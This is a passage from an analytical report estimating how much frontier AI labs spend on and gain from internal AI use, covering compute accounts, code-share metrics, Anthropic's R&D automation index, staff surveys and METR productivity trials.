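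Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware subtracts the $2.38 billion spent on customers and at most $640 million for free users, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. R&D World puts Anthropic's total R&D expense for the same period at $9.74 billion, so compute was probably about 60% of it. The $5.93 billion includes the compute used by the staff's agents, but the accounts don't separate it from the compute used for experiments.

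Earlier estimates have the same gap, as this table shows.

| Company and period | Research compute | Compute for customers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | about $1.8 billion (the remainder) | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion | Tom's Hardware |
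| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI's method for estimating Anthropic's 2025 spending shows how internal use can be counted under an unexpected expense category. The Information reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a projected loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which puts total expenses at $9.7 billion. It also reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch AI took to be its research compute. The 40% margin implied that serving customers cost $2.7 billion. Epoch AI assigned the remaining $2.9 billion to staff and everything else.

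The $2.7 billion can't include internal use, because it is derived from revenue. If the $4.1 billion reported for training also left out the staff's own use of Claude, that use is in the $2.9 billion, where an analyst would mistake the cost of running AI for the cost of employing people. That omission seems unlikely, because Epoch AI also cites reports that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, exactly the sum of $4.1 billion and $2.7 billion. If the $6.8 billion is an independent figure, the two categories cover all of the compute, and the $4.1 billion must include internal use. If a reporter got it by adding the same two numbers, it isn't evidence that the $4.1 billion includes internal use.

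These press figures fit reasonably well with the accounts that Anthropic later filed. Tom's Hardware gives revenue of $1.16 billion and serving costs of $1.02 billion for the first half of 2025, a margin of 12%. A 40% margin for the full year would require about 50% in the second half, which is plausible for a margin that was rising from 12% to 85%.

OpenAI's internal inference would belong in the roughly 90% of its 2024 research compute that didn't go to final training runs, among what Denain and Wu call "other R&D workloads". It was presumably tiny in 2024, when OpenAI's staff didn't yet have Codex, but you couldn't tell from the category whether agents took 1% of it or 20%.

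Later accounts for OpenAI are less reliable because the company has filed confidentially for its own share sale, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said won't happen in 2026. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* discusses OpenAI's audited statement for 2025, which the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and it paid close to half of those costs, about $17 billion, to Microsoft. That is near the $16.3 billion of cloud spending that Epoch AI uses, but the match is only approximate because OpenAI also rents chips from other companies and may pay Microsoft for more than chips. None of these totals separates internal use either.

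Even an exact R&D figure would depend on how a company divides the cost of chips that serve several purposes. Anthropic runs its compute as a single shared pool and doesn't disclose how it splits the cost between training, research and customers. The same chip may serve customers at noon and run staff agents at midnight. Investors watch gross margin closely, so every lab has a reason to put doubtful cases under R&D. Doing so raises the apparent cost of research and lowers the apparent cost of serving customers, without any change in how the chips are used.

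The cost of internal use could also appear elsewhere in a company's accounts. Accountants usually charge a cost to the department that incurred it, so the agents that a recruiter uses could appear under administration. If staff pay for another company's model, their use could be recorded as software and left out of the compute total. Denain and Wu also point out that Z.ai's figure covers fees to outside computing services but not the hardware that Z.ai owns. Internal inference on a company's own machines would appear as depreciation, the yearly share of what it paid for them.

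Long contracts make internal use even harder to see. Anthropic pays for compute as its suppliers make it available, whether or not anyone uses it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company has $70.7 billion of purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027. If staff double their use of agents one month, the rent stays the same, and the accounts change only if Anthropic's cost allocation rule moves some of the rent from one line to another.

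Extra use does add to spending when the pool runs out, because Anthropic then rents chips for short periods, typically at a higher price. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half of the nearly $10 billion that all its compute and infrastructure cost. It went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Customer demand was also growing fast, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the $5 billion was due to internal use.

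### Anthropic's internal use after April 2026

Anthropic's amended filing from November contains two figures about internal use, neither of them a dollar amount. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the value of the staff's use of Claude at customer prices first exceeded the company's monthly personnel expenses in April 2026. Those expenses exclude stock-based pay, which is a large part of what AI researchers earn. The value of internal use also grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

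A 250-fold rise in eight months is almost exactly one doubling a month, the same rate Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's researchers. If the growth was steady, internal use rose about 31-fold between April and September.

Converting this to dollars requires a headcount. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the last twelve months. Anthropic's revenue over that time was about $35 billion, so Mint must have used a headcount of about 5,300. If salary and benefits averaged $20,000 a month per person, which may well be too low, Anthropic's personnel expenses were a little over $100 million a month.

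If internal use was worth $100 million in April, it would have been worth about $3 billion in September. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $5.7 billion a month, so its staff's use of Claude, at list prices, would have equaled more than half of what all its customers paid. If the chips cost 15 cents per dollar of list price, that use would have cost roughly $470 million a month, about a seventh of the company's compute spending that quarter. If about two-thirds of that spending again went to R&D, agents would have used about a fifth of the research compute.

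The estimate assumes steady growth, but growth may have been uneven. If use had already grown 100-fold by April, it would have grown only another 2.5-fold by September, to $250 million a month, and the chips would cost about 1% of compute spending. But internal use in January would then have been worth only $1 million, or about $200 per employee, which seems low for a company that sells a coding agent. The growth was probably somewhere between these two patterns.

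The number of agents gives another check. Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents at work at any time in August. They would use about $820 million a month at the $38 an hour estimated for OpenAI, or about $390 million at Steinberger's $18. Assuming steady growth instead gives about $1.6 billion for August, two to four times as much. The count of 30,000 excludes agents outside the main internal platform, which could explain some of the gap. Some could also come from how Anthropic defines internal use. The filing mentions Claude generating and processing training data and automating evaluations. If Anthropic's figure for internal use includes that work, it covers more than coding agents and isn't comparable with OpenAI's.

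By these estimates, agents accounted for perhaps 2% to 14% of Anthropic's compute spending in late summer. That is well above the share calculated for every 1,000 OpenAI researchers, although the Anthropic figure covers the whole company and a later month. In April, the chips for $100 million of internal use would have cost about $15 million, or 1.5% of an average month's research compute in the first half of the year. The first-half accounts would have looked much the same without internal use. In the second half, internal use could be one of the larger items within R&D, but the accounts would still not list it separately.

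### Tokens and chip time drift apart

The conversions above hold only for a particular year's chips. In its November *Data Insights* entry, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. It based the first figure on chip sales and an index of how well chips run models, and the second on the 8-bit operations it uses to define H100-equivalents. The same number of H100-equivalents could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

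H100-equivalents leave out much of what matters for agents. For example, Epoch AI (2026) counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100s based only on how fast it does 8-bit operations, but an agent that mostly rereads stored text depends at least as much on how quickly the chip can fetch data from memory. H100-equivalents can therefore understate how many agents a newer chip with faster memory can run, which is probably one reason for the gap between 4.6 and 2.6.

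Suppose a lab's agents processed ten times as many tokens this year as last, and the lab's chips improved at the worldwide rate. The agents would need only 5.7 times as many H100-equivalents, so measuring internal use in chip time would show little more than half of the growth in tokens. Someone who converted token counts to chips at last year's rate would overestimate the chips needed by nearly 80%, and might wrongly conclude that agents were crowding out experiments.

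When staff switch to a model that costs less per task, growth in the API-price value of their usage understates growth in the work their agents do. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, partly through a lower price and partly through better efficiency. If Anthropic's staff switched from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and kept doing the same tasks, the API-price value of their usage would fall by about 40%.

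Fast Mode has the opposite effect, raising the dollar value of the same tokens. Steinberger's bill was more than four times what he estimated for those tokens at normal speed. Fast Mode probably doesn't take exactly four times the chips, since a provider can charge whatever customers will pay for speed. OpenAI's researchers don't pay for their tokens, so they have good reason to choose the faster setting. OpenAI doesn't break down its daily figures by speed, so some of the climb from $150 to $600 over the summer could come from the same agents running in a more expensive mode.

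## Code shares and ratings of who leads the work

AI companies published the share of their code that AI writes well before they published token counts or agent hours. A code share is the fraction of a company's new code that it credits to AI, and Google gave one as early as October 2024. Little usage data exists from 2024 and 2025, and code shares from those years are not a direct substitute because they describe what the work produced and who typed it. Companies also count both in different ways.

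### How to compute a code share

Programmers save their changes in batches called commits. When a batch is ready, they merge it into the shared codebase, often after a colleague has reviewed it as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge. The simplest code share is the number of AI-written lines merged in a month divided by the total number of lines merged that month.

Whether AI wrote most of the code can depend on whether lines or commits are counted. If an agent merges one commit of 900 lines while people merge nine commits totalling 100 lines, AI wrote 90% of the lines and 10% of the commits. Line counts also include reformatting, so an agent that reformats every line of a 10,000-line file is credited with writing 10,000 lines without changing what the program does.

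A code share depends just as much on its denominator. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 4.5% of all public commits on the code-hosting site GitHub. That was 2.6 million commits a week, which implies about 58 million public commits a week in all. Anthropic puts GitHub's total at 275 million a week by mid-2026, presumably including private code. The same 2.6 million would be less than 1% of that total, but this would understate Claude Code's share, because the total would include its private commits and the 2.6 million would not.

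Measuring AI's share of code also requires knowing which lines AI wrote, which usually means relying on labels that the tools leave behind. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counted 136.1 million labelled commits and pull requests on public GitHub and credited 77% of them to Claude Code. It warns that the units differ, since it counts OpenAI's Codex in pull requests and another agent, Replit, in checkpoints saved after each prompt. Labelling practices can also change suddenly. Users of the code editor Cursor were already writing code with AI before February 2026, but Cursor labelled almost none of that work until then, according to Amplifying. It then labelled roughly a million commits a month through the spring.

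Code shares are also ambiguous for older autocomplete tools, which suggest the next few words or lines for the programmer to accept or ignore. A company can divide the characters people accepted by the total they accepted or typed, but it must still decide how to count pasted text and suggestions that somebody accepts and then rewrites. A person using autocomplete also steers every line, while a person using an agent may describe the change in a sentence and see the code only when it is finished, or not at all. Half of a company's code could come from AI in either case, but agents would use far more inference.

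### What the companies report

Anthropic has the best-documented data on code share over time. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's codebase before Claude Code was released as a research preview in February 2025, and more than 80% in May 2026.

Anthropic's leaders have said publicly that the share is 90% or more. According to a footnote to the 80% figure, their number includes scripts and experimental code, much of which is never merged, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production. The company also considers the 80% conservative because its system for crediting lines to Claude has gaps, and because the uncredited lines include auto-generated code that people didn't write either, such as files that ordinary software produces from a template.

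In an invented example, Anthropic merges 1,000 lines of code. Its system credits 820 of them to Claude and misses another 60 that Claude wrote. Ordinary software generated 70, and people typed 50. The reported share is 82%. Leaving out the generated lines raises it to 88%, and crediting Claude with the 60 missing lines raises it to 95%. Including another 1,000 lines from unmerged scripts, 980 of them Claude's, raises it to 96%. Figures of 80% and 90% can therefore easily describe the same company in the same month, depending on which lines are counted and how they are credited.

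News coverage has sometimes confused the two. The Next Web's headline on the June report put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at 80%, while The Decoder's headline put it at over 90%. A widely shared post claimed that 80% of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) points out that the 80% refers to code, not headcount.

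The share of new code that Google says is AI-generated rose from about 25% in October 2024 to 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% by April 2026. Google describes this as code that AI generates and engineers then review and approve. That could include both accepted autocomplete suggestions and changes completed by agents. The mix probably shifted a lot between 2024 and 2026, so the three figures may not measure quite the same thing. The description also doesn't specify whether Google counts lines or characters, or how it treats generated files. The figures cover the whole company, and Google DeepMind's researchers are a small part of a workforce that mostly builds search, advertising, phones and cloud services.

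Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that software had written perhaps 20 to 30% of the code in the company's repositories. He didn't explain how this was counted, and "written by software" could include files generated without AI. He also seemed to mean all of Microsoft's code, not only new code, and that share would change much more slowly. If a company with 10 million lines of code adds a million in a year and AI writes 80% of the new ones, those AI-written lines make up only about 7% of the total. At the same event, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta predicted that AI would do maybe half of the development within a year. OpenAI's data on internal use, described earlier, measure tokens and running time, so they don't depend on deciding who wrote a line.

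| Company | Date | Share credited to AI | What the company counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | before February 2025 | low single digits | lines merged to production |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | over 80% | lines merged to production |
| Anthropic's leaders | by June 2026 | 90% or more | all code, including scripts and experiments |
| Google | October 2024 | about 25% | new code that engineers approved, unit unknown |
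| Google | autumn 2025 | 50% | same description |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | same description |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | perhaps 20–30% | code in its repositories, rule unknown |

### Lines merged per engineer

A share shows how the code divides between people and AI but not how much code there is. Anthropic also published the quantity. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 once Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The report's introduction gives the comparison period as 2021 to 2025. Since output was already rising in 2025, that baseline should be somewhat higher, and the multiple somewhat lower.)

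The two figures together give a rough check on Claude's share of merged code. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all written by people or ordinary software, the same engineer would merge 800 a day in 2026. If exactly 80% of those were Claude's, the other 160 would be 60% more than the engineer's entire 2024 output. People probably aren't writing that much more code by hand, and one employee said they hadn't written any in about five months. Either Claude's true share was closer to 90%, or the uncredited lines are mostly generated files and Claude's work that the system missed. Both possibilities support Anthropic's claim that its 80% is conservative.

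Anthropic says the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because lines measure quantity rather than quality. It also says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes one reason to pad the count. Still, when code takes almost no effort to write, it is worth writing for smaller benefits. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But no one at Anthropic had been willing to spend four years on those errors, so the work was presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

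Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar argument in October 2025. It expected engineers to become much less than ten times as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, and guessed less than twice, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of very low-value code. A reader replied that this was surprising if the 90% covered only code committed to the relevant repositories, which ought to exclude throwaway code. That depends on how well the code is reviewed, though, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

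Anthropic's later disclosures fit Redwood's guess fairly well. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, said Claude was writing a "large majority" of merged production code. Anthropic also judged that AI made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Staff give higher numbers when asked about their own output (see the next section).

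### Anthropic's index of who leads

An engineer who accepts Claude's code line by line might report the same code share as one who hands Claude a problem and comes back two hours later. In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype measure that distinguishes the two, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, in the same blog post as its count of agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way to track how far AI is building the next version of itself.

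The index uses the six-point scale that Epoch AI proposed along with its list of research tasks. At level 0, AI adds nothing to the task. Levels 1 and 2 cover light help. At level 3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of the task while a person directs it closely. At level 4 ("leads"), AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI works alone.

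In the example of the crashing training jobs from the start of the report, Claude worked out for itself which logs to read and which settings to try. That looks like level 4. At level 3, the engineer would have told Claude what to read and try. At level 5, as Mint describes it, Claude would have had to identify the problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy the fix, all with no person involved.

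Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and no area measured had reached level 5. So at least 64% was at level 3, where people still direct the work closely.

Anthropic got these numbers from its own work records, including Slack messages and other documents. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that in July 2026 the researchers sampled 20% of activities each week, and that a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks. With that many tasks, chance alone would move a share of 26% by less than one percentage point, but errors in choosing and rating the tasks could move it much further.

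Estimates based on work records can make AI's share look larger than it is. An agent logs everything it does, while a researcher who spends an afternoon thinking about which experiment to drop may leave one line in Slack.

The share of work Claude leads also depends on how tasks are weighted. If Claude leads 26 tasks that would each take a person an hour, and people direct 74 that would each take an eight-hour day, Claude leads 26% of the tasks but only 4% of the work measured in human time. Weighting by human time seems better for a study of research labour, but it requires estimating how long each task would have taken a person.

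Claude also does the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of any standard method. Choosing between levels 3 and 4 takes judgement, and most of the work is at level 3. If Claude wrongly rated one in ten level 3 tasks as level 4, and made no mistakes in the other direction, the true share at level 4 would be about 19%, not 26%.

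The February figure limits how lenient the rater can be. If much of Anthropic's work was already at level 3 that month, a rater that wrongly rated one in ten level 3 tasks as level 4 would have put several percent of the work at level 4, but the rater put under 1% there. This holds only if the same rater, with the same instructions, scored both months. The ratings would also be easy to check. People could rate a few hundred of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and Anthropic could publish how often they agreed.

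The share of tasks that reach a threshold can also rise a lot when the work changes only a little. If every task had been at level 3 in February and a quarter of them at level 4 by August, the average would have gone from 3 to 3.25. The rise from under 1% to 26% is real on this scale, but it doesn't mean that Claude contributes 26 times as much.

The share of tasks that Claude leads also depends on which tasks are counted. As a commenter on the Redwood Research blog wrote, measures such as the fraction of work done by AI ignore that having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose that in February a lab had 100 tasks and Claude led one of them. By August people still direct the other 99, but Claude also leads 34 new tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude's share has risen from 1% to 26% (35 of 134 tasks), although it has taken over none of the tasks that people led.

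Anthropic seems to have checked for the opposite problem. If people handed their old tasks to Claude and moved on to new ones, a fixed list of old tasks would overstate how much AI had taken over. According to TecnoAndroid, a comparison with the tasks of January 2026 showed no increase in entirely new tasks done by people. This makes an overstatement less likely, but it doesn't rule out the 34 extra tasks in the example, because Claude does those.

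The claim that no measured area is fully autonomous has some outside support. METR's reviewers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they were told research there advances mainly with AI help rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish wrote that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Both accounts rest partly on what Anthropic's staff told METR, so they are not fully independent of the index.

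The claim also depends on how strictly one defines level 5. A summary by Envisioning, a technology research site, gives Epoch AI's definition as end-to-end work with "little or no human involvement". Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes Anthropic's level 5 as having no human in the loop. A fix that an engineer glances at before approving could count as level 5 under the looser definition but level 4 under the stricter one. A lab that requires a person to approve every change would never reach level 5 under the stricter definition, however capable its models were.

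Anthropic has tested Claude's judgement more directly. It picked 129 moments from research sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the idea from Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 51% of the time and the idea from Mythos Preview (April 2026) 64% of the time.

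Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher had gone wrong. To check the judge, it ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was good, and the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. If researchers went wrong at a quarter of all such moments, a model with these scores would have the better idea about 31% of the time. A lab that let the model choose every step would be worse off, which is consistent with an index in which people direct most of the work.

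### The same share from ten times the tokens

Neither a code share nor the index measures how much AI a lab uses. Consider two invented labs that each merge a million lines of code a month, 800,000 of them written by AI. At lab A, one agent works on each change, and it reads and writes about 3,000 tokens per merged line. At lab B, five agents attempt each change, using 15,000 tokens per merged line in total, and the lab keeps the best attempt. Other agents review and test the code, which takes another 6,000. Others monitor training runs and analyse experiments, which produces no merged code but adds the equivalent of 9,000 tokens per merged line.

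| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Lines merged per month | 1 million | 1 million |
| Lines written by AI | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Code share | 80% | 80% |
| Tokens per AI-written line | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Tokens per month | 2.4 billion | 24 billion |

Both labs would report 80%, though lab B uses its models ten times as much. If the extra agents do useful work, lab B also learns more from its experiments and merges better code, but its share stays the same. Lab B's habits are realistic. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed code change, and estimated that doing so from the start would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service, claude.ai. These reviews use tokens but add no lines of code.

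The share also can't go above 100%. With a AI-written lines and h other lines, it is

share = a / (a + h)

If people keep writing the same amount of code, AI has to write 4 lines for each of theirs to reach an 80% share, 9 to reach 90% and 99 to reach 99%, so each further point takes more AI output than the last. Dividing AI's share, a, by the remaining share, h, gives the ratio of AI lines to other lines. This ratio tracks AI output only while people write a steady amount of code. As they stop, h falls towards zero and the ratio rises sharply even if AI writes no more than before.

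Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code has grown much less than the amount of code it writes per engineer. Counting "low single digits" as 3%, the share rose about 27-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. Total lines per engineer rose eightfold in that time, so Claude's lines per engineer rose more than 200-fold. From 80%, the share can grow by only another quarter before it reaches 100%. Staff use of Claude, which rose more than 250-fold in eight months according to the company's filing, is limited only by the supply of chips.

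## Surveys, experiments and pauses: what internal use adds to research

By mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation had 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. How much research they added depends on uplift, which is how much more people produce with AI than they would without it. If a team with agents produces U times as much as it would alone, and runs r agent-workdays for each workday of its own, the average agent-workday is worth

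w = (U − 1) / r

human workdays. At a ratio of 3.1, an uplift of 1.4 makes an agent-workday worth about an eighth of a human one, and an uplift of 4 makes it worth nearly a whole one. A lab can read r from its logs. Estimating U is much harder, because nobody sees what the same team would have done without agents.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

People who use AI change what they work on, so uplift can be defined in more than one way. In a May note, METR (2026) distinguishes old tasks, which people would do in a normal day without AI, from new tasks, which they choose once they have it. AI saves a different amount of time on each set, which gives two measures of uplift. A third, uplift in value, compares the value of a day's output with and without AI, and under some simplifying assumptions it falls between the other two.

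In METR's example, an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on pull requests. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. AI therefore raises the engineer's daily output from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request to four of each. The old day's work would take 4.8 hours with AI, so uplift on old tasks is 67%. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 200%. If the value of a day is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it has risen by 124%.

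Each extra pull request was worth an hour of the engineer's time, but not five, so counting each as five hours saved exaggerates the benefit. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people take on only because AI has made it quick. The 800 error fixes that Claude made at Anthropic may be Cadillac tasks.

Uplift in value belongs in the formula above, but people find it easier to judge speed. METR's ordering also assumes that people know how much AI helps them with each task, but there is good evidence that they often don't.

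### What staff report

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, as with no AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on even without AI. That is close to uplift on old tasks, so accurate answers would, if anything, understate the gain in value. But Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower than respondents estimated, because many may not have thought carefully about biases or the exact definition, and METR had found developers overestimating their gains.

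Anthropic's other surveys from that period were about the same size or much smaller. Its 2025 survey covered 132 people, and those it published with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 covered fewer than 20 each, according to METR (2026). In a separate review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

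Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, and asked separately how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three questions measured value, with medians ranging from 1.4 to 2 times. The first asked how many months the respondent would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another asked how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. METR designed the third, about the fraction of value, so that its answers should be roughly the reciprocal of answers to the first, but they weren't. Some of the gap between 1.4 and 2 is therefore probably noise in people's answers.

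METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about its earlier findings and corrected for them. It also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public output from two of them, and it is confident that both overstated their gains. The sample is far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, many other respondents came through its staff's contacts, and over a third were academics or PhD students.

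Anthropic staff have since reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls for METR's assessment of the company in autumn 2026, staff who used its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was twice the figure they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the company's.

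### Working back from lines of code

Instead of asking people, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) started from the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer at Anthropic. He treats research output Y as a combination of code C and everything else N, such as thinking, writing and running experiments:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If code output rises M-fold and nothing else changes, research output rises by a factor of M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, that factor is 2.83.

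Kwa then checked whether the uplift depends on how easily code can replace other research work, and found that it stays within about 3% of 2.83 over a wide range of cases. If code can't replace much, researchers would spend less of their time coding as it got faster. In one such case, they produce eight times the code by coding 23 times as fast, while spending only 17% of their time on it. If code replaces other work easily, they would spend most of their time coding, and a fivefold speed-up would be enough. Kwa attributes the stable uplift partly to a coincidence, since 8 is close to e squared, where the effect of substitution nearly cancels out.

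The estimate depends far more on β. The uplift is 1.9 with β at 0.3 and 4.3 with β at 0.7. Kwa uses 0.5 because it is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and acknowledges that a more thorough analysis should vary β.

The uplift estimate also depends on what the extra lines are worth. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa divides the eightfold rise by 1.83, near the middle of that range, to get a 4.4-fold rise. If AI also speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. His central estimate is about 2.5, not counting help with work other than code. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

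This table puts the estimates into the formula for the worth of an agent-workday.

| Source of the estimate | Uplift | Worth of an agent-workday, at 3.1 per human workday |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, lowest value question | 1.4 | 0.13 human workdays |
| METR's survey, highest value question | 2 | 0.32 |
| Kwa | 2.5 | 0.48 |
| Anthropic's March poll | 4 | 0.97 |
| Anthropic staff in October, from The Indian Express | 12 | 3.5 |

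The ratio of 3.1 comes from OpenAI, but none of these estimates do. If Anthropic runs more agents per person, as its count of 30,000 suggests, each agent is worth less than the table shows.

A 12-fold uplift is hard to reconcile with how fast Anthropic's models improved. METR found that the models' benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Part of the gap is because staff compared their work with having no AI, whereas the earlier period already included some AI help. Research also depends on compute. Kwa cites a rule from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that rule, a 12-fold labour uplift with the same compute would make research 3.9 times as fast.

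The same rule, applied in reverse, gives the labour uplift that METR's estimate implies. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, which would make AI's part about 1.7-fold. That requires a labour uplift of about 2.7 beyond any help staff already had. METR's wider range for the pace, 1.3 to 3 times, would put the uplift between 1.5 and 5.7. METR also warned that its benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the improvement.

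### Trials

The evidence that developers overestimate their gains comes mainly from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

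The developers mostly used a code editor and models from early 2025, and they knew their projects well, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI labs in 2026. The gap of almost 40 percentage points between what the developers believed and what was measured matters more. It may have narrowed as people gained experience, but nobody has shown this.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals run from a substantial speed-up to tasks taking 9% longer. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that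 AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks it probably underestimated the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which discouraged some people from taking part.

Agents also made task times harder to measure, because developers who worked on something else while an agent ran struggled to say how long the task had taken them. An AI lab that ran the same trial on its researchers would have this problem with nearly every task.

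Another approach is to estimate how long finished work would have taken by hand. METR (2026) did this for seven of its technical staff, using records of their Claude Code sessions from January 2026. It estimated that Claude Code cut the time they spent by a factor of between 1.5 and 13 on the tasks where they used it. METR treats these numbers as a soft upper bound on the true uplift, since they cover only tasks that people chose to give to an agent. Epoch AI likewise says of its study of the engineers who build OpenAI's Codex that the time needed to replicate their output by hand exaggerates the gain, because without AI they would have built less or built something different.

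The latest trial compared two AI models, so no participant had to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot in which all participants tried to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is extra training for an existing model.) METR randomly assigned them to Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both Anthropic models, and gave them eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

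A fixed task also stops people from choosing the work that suits AI best. But the pilot measures the gain from one model to the next, so the uplift over working without AI remains unknown. It also counts the participants' hours but not their agents' hours. If the Fable 5 group's agents ran longer or used more tokens, an hour of Fable 5 is worth less than 1.8 hours of Opus 4.6. Finally, the task has a clear score, and agents do best on tasks of that kind.

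### Agents with a score to improve

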